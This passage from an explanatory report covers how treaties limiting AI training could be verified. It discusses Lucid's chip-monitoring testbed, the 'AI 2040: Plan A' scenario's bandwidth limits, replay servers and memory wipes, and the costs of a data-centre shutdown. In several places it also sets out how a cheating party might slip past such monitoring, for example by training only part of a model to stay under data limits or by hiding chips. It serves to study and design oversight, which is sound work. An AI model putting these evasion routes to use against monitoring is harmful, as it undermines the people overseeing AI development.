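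The system has to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. It also has to detect when somebody moves the chips without permission or network traffic exceeds an approved limit. Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find.

A 10% error makes little difference with 16 chips, but the same error in the total for 10,000 chips over 90 days could hide 90,000 chip-days, about three times what Shavit's figures imply for training PaLM. The repaired system would also need another round of attacks, because fixing every known vulnerability doesn't show that the next team will find none.

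Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to expand such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it can't detect undeclared chips. Lucid allows 18 months for the project. Its plan, published by August 2026, contains no results. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, but Lucid writes that it is getting the project started.

### How "AI 2040: Plan A" would use these tools

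AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove which code they ran. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt their work at any time. This would need something like a guarantee processor, which is still only a design.

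The plan also describes how to let chips run finished models but not train new ones. Operators would remove the fast links between racks, a more drastic version of the bandwidth limits that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Taps would record the remaining traffic, and a separate server would replay a sample of it using only approved code and weights. Regular memory wipes would remove anything else.

AI Futures Project estimates that the parties might keep unmonitored chips down to 0.1% of the world's computing capacity, at the optimistic end of its range. That gives the designers a rough target of making training on monitored chips 1,000 times slower, at which point all those chips together could train about as fast as the unmonitored ones. Slowing them further would achieve little, since a cheater would use the unmonitored chips instead.

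### Where newer work departs from the plan

Removing the fast links may slow training much less than that. The frontend links can also carry large amounts of data, so the verifier would have to limit their speed too. Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes per second. A recent 72-billion-weight model called Covenant-72B was trained with updates compressed to 1/146 of their usual size, exchanged every 30 steps. With the same method, an update for a model with one trillion weights would take:

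1 trillion × 4 bytes ÷ 146 ≈ 27 gigabytes

27 gigabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second ≈ 46 minutes

If each step takes ten seconds, the racks would train for five minutes and then spend 46 minutes sending the update. Training would take about ten times as long, far short of 1,000 times. But Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, while a leading data centre would need thousands, so the slowdown there could be quite different.

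Memory wipes could help to close the gap by erasing a rack's progress before the rack can send much of it to others. The wipes would have to be frequent, which looks practical on Amodo's estimates only if the disks sit outside the racks. The parties would then have to monitor those disks separately.

Only the verifier has to trust the plan's replay server, so the prover risks exposing its training methods and its customers' messages. Cankaya would address this by having three sets of computers check each other. Under a 2026 proposal by Reuter and colleagues, the prover instead does the replay on its own computers, without showing the verifier the program. The prover has to reproduce each output from a fixed model using a small input and a limited amount of computing.

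These limits would still allow ordinary answers, because a prompt of one million tokens is only about two megabytes. But to continue a training run, a computer needs the current weights and other numbers from the previous step. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these would take up roughly 10–20 terabytes, or five to ten million times as much as the prompt. A cheater might reduce the amount of data needed by training only a small part of the model, so researchers still have to test whether the limits would stop such tricks.

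Plan A also sets zero-knowledge proofs aside because they take too much computation, but proving only a random sample of requests would take far less. At FlashProve's measured overhead, a data centre that reserved 0.1% of its chips for proofs could prove roughly one in every 80,000 requests of the kind Anthropic tested.

The day after publishing the plan, AI Futures Project listed research still to be done on whether it is feasible and desirable.

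### How much money and time would it take?

The field is still tiny. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical research into verification for international agreements. He counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, at most two of which have more than five full-time staff.

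£15 million is roughly $20 million, or about 0.2% of what xAI's Colossus 1 cost. Milton argues that a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in the lead, and acknowledges that Amodo would benefit. His spending figures are therefore best read as informed estimates, bearing in mind that he wants spending to increase.

More money would help, but some of the work needs people a startup can't easily hire. Milton points out that realistic attacks on the system require offensive skills of the kind national security agencies have. He wants Britain's AI Security Institute to start a verification team with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and he wants governments to hold joint experiments in 2027. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

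There is no reliable estimate of when a treaty-grade system could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. It says that existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others need major investment. Baker and colleagues stress that many of the technologies haven't been built or tested under pressure.

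Lucid's schedule shows why "a few years" is plausible but uncertain. If the project began in the summer of 2026, it would end around early 2028 with a tested system for 16 chips. A data centre with 200,000 chips has 12,500 times as many, and its owner would have to let engineers install equipment on links in daily commercial use. Cankaya hopes to shorten the process by choosing parts that fit existing data centres, but in June 2026 even the basic plan in Cankaya's working paper was still open to change.

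In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare before deciding whether to slow AI development. They aren't certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm, but they warn that the Institute for Progress's plan to shift resources out of risky research would be impossible without preparation now.

### What if governments agreed to a pause today?

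AI Frontiers is much more optimistic about how soon governments could act. It argues that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run by working alongside a company's staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. Inspectors could start without waiting for new taps or proofs.

Simple inspections could plausibly verify large training runs at known sites, especially if a company cooperates, and could support an early agreement. Verification is much harder between rival states, because inspectors who can see enough to recognise secret training may also learn how to copy it. The unfinished technology would let a state prove compliance while giving a rival less access.

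If the United States and China agreed to a strict pause before that technology was ready, the safest way to enforce it might be to switch off the largest AI data centres. Inspectors can check whether a building is drawing power and lock its electrical equipment without reading any prompts. They would still have to look for hidden chips, but they wouldn't have to work out what the known ones were computing.

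A shutdown would cost a data centre with 200,000 chips about $78 million a day in lost revenue, if all the chips had been serving customers and, as Cankaya estimates, a 256-chip unit might earn $100,000 a day. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the models would also lose them. Governments would therefore face pressure to make exceptions almost immediately, and for each exception they would need some way to show that the chips were doing only what the agreement allowed.

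The parties could switch data centres back on in stages as the tools improved. They might begin with small groups of chips that run approved models over slow links, since inspectors can check cables and traffic limits without seeing much secret data. Sampled re-execution could follow once an independent team had tried to defeat it. Training would probably come last, because the methods for checking it are the least developed.
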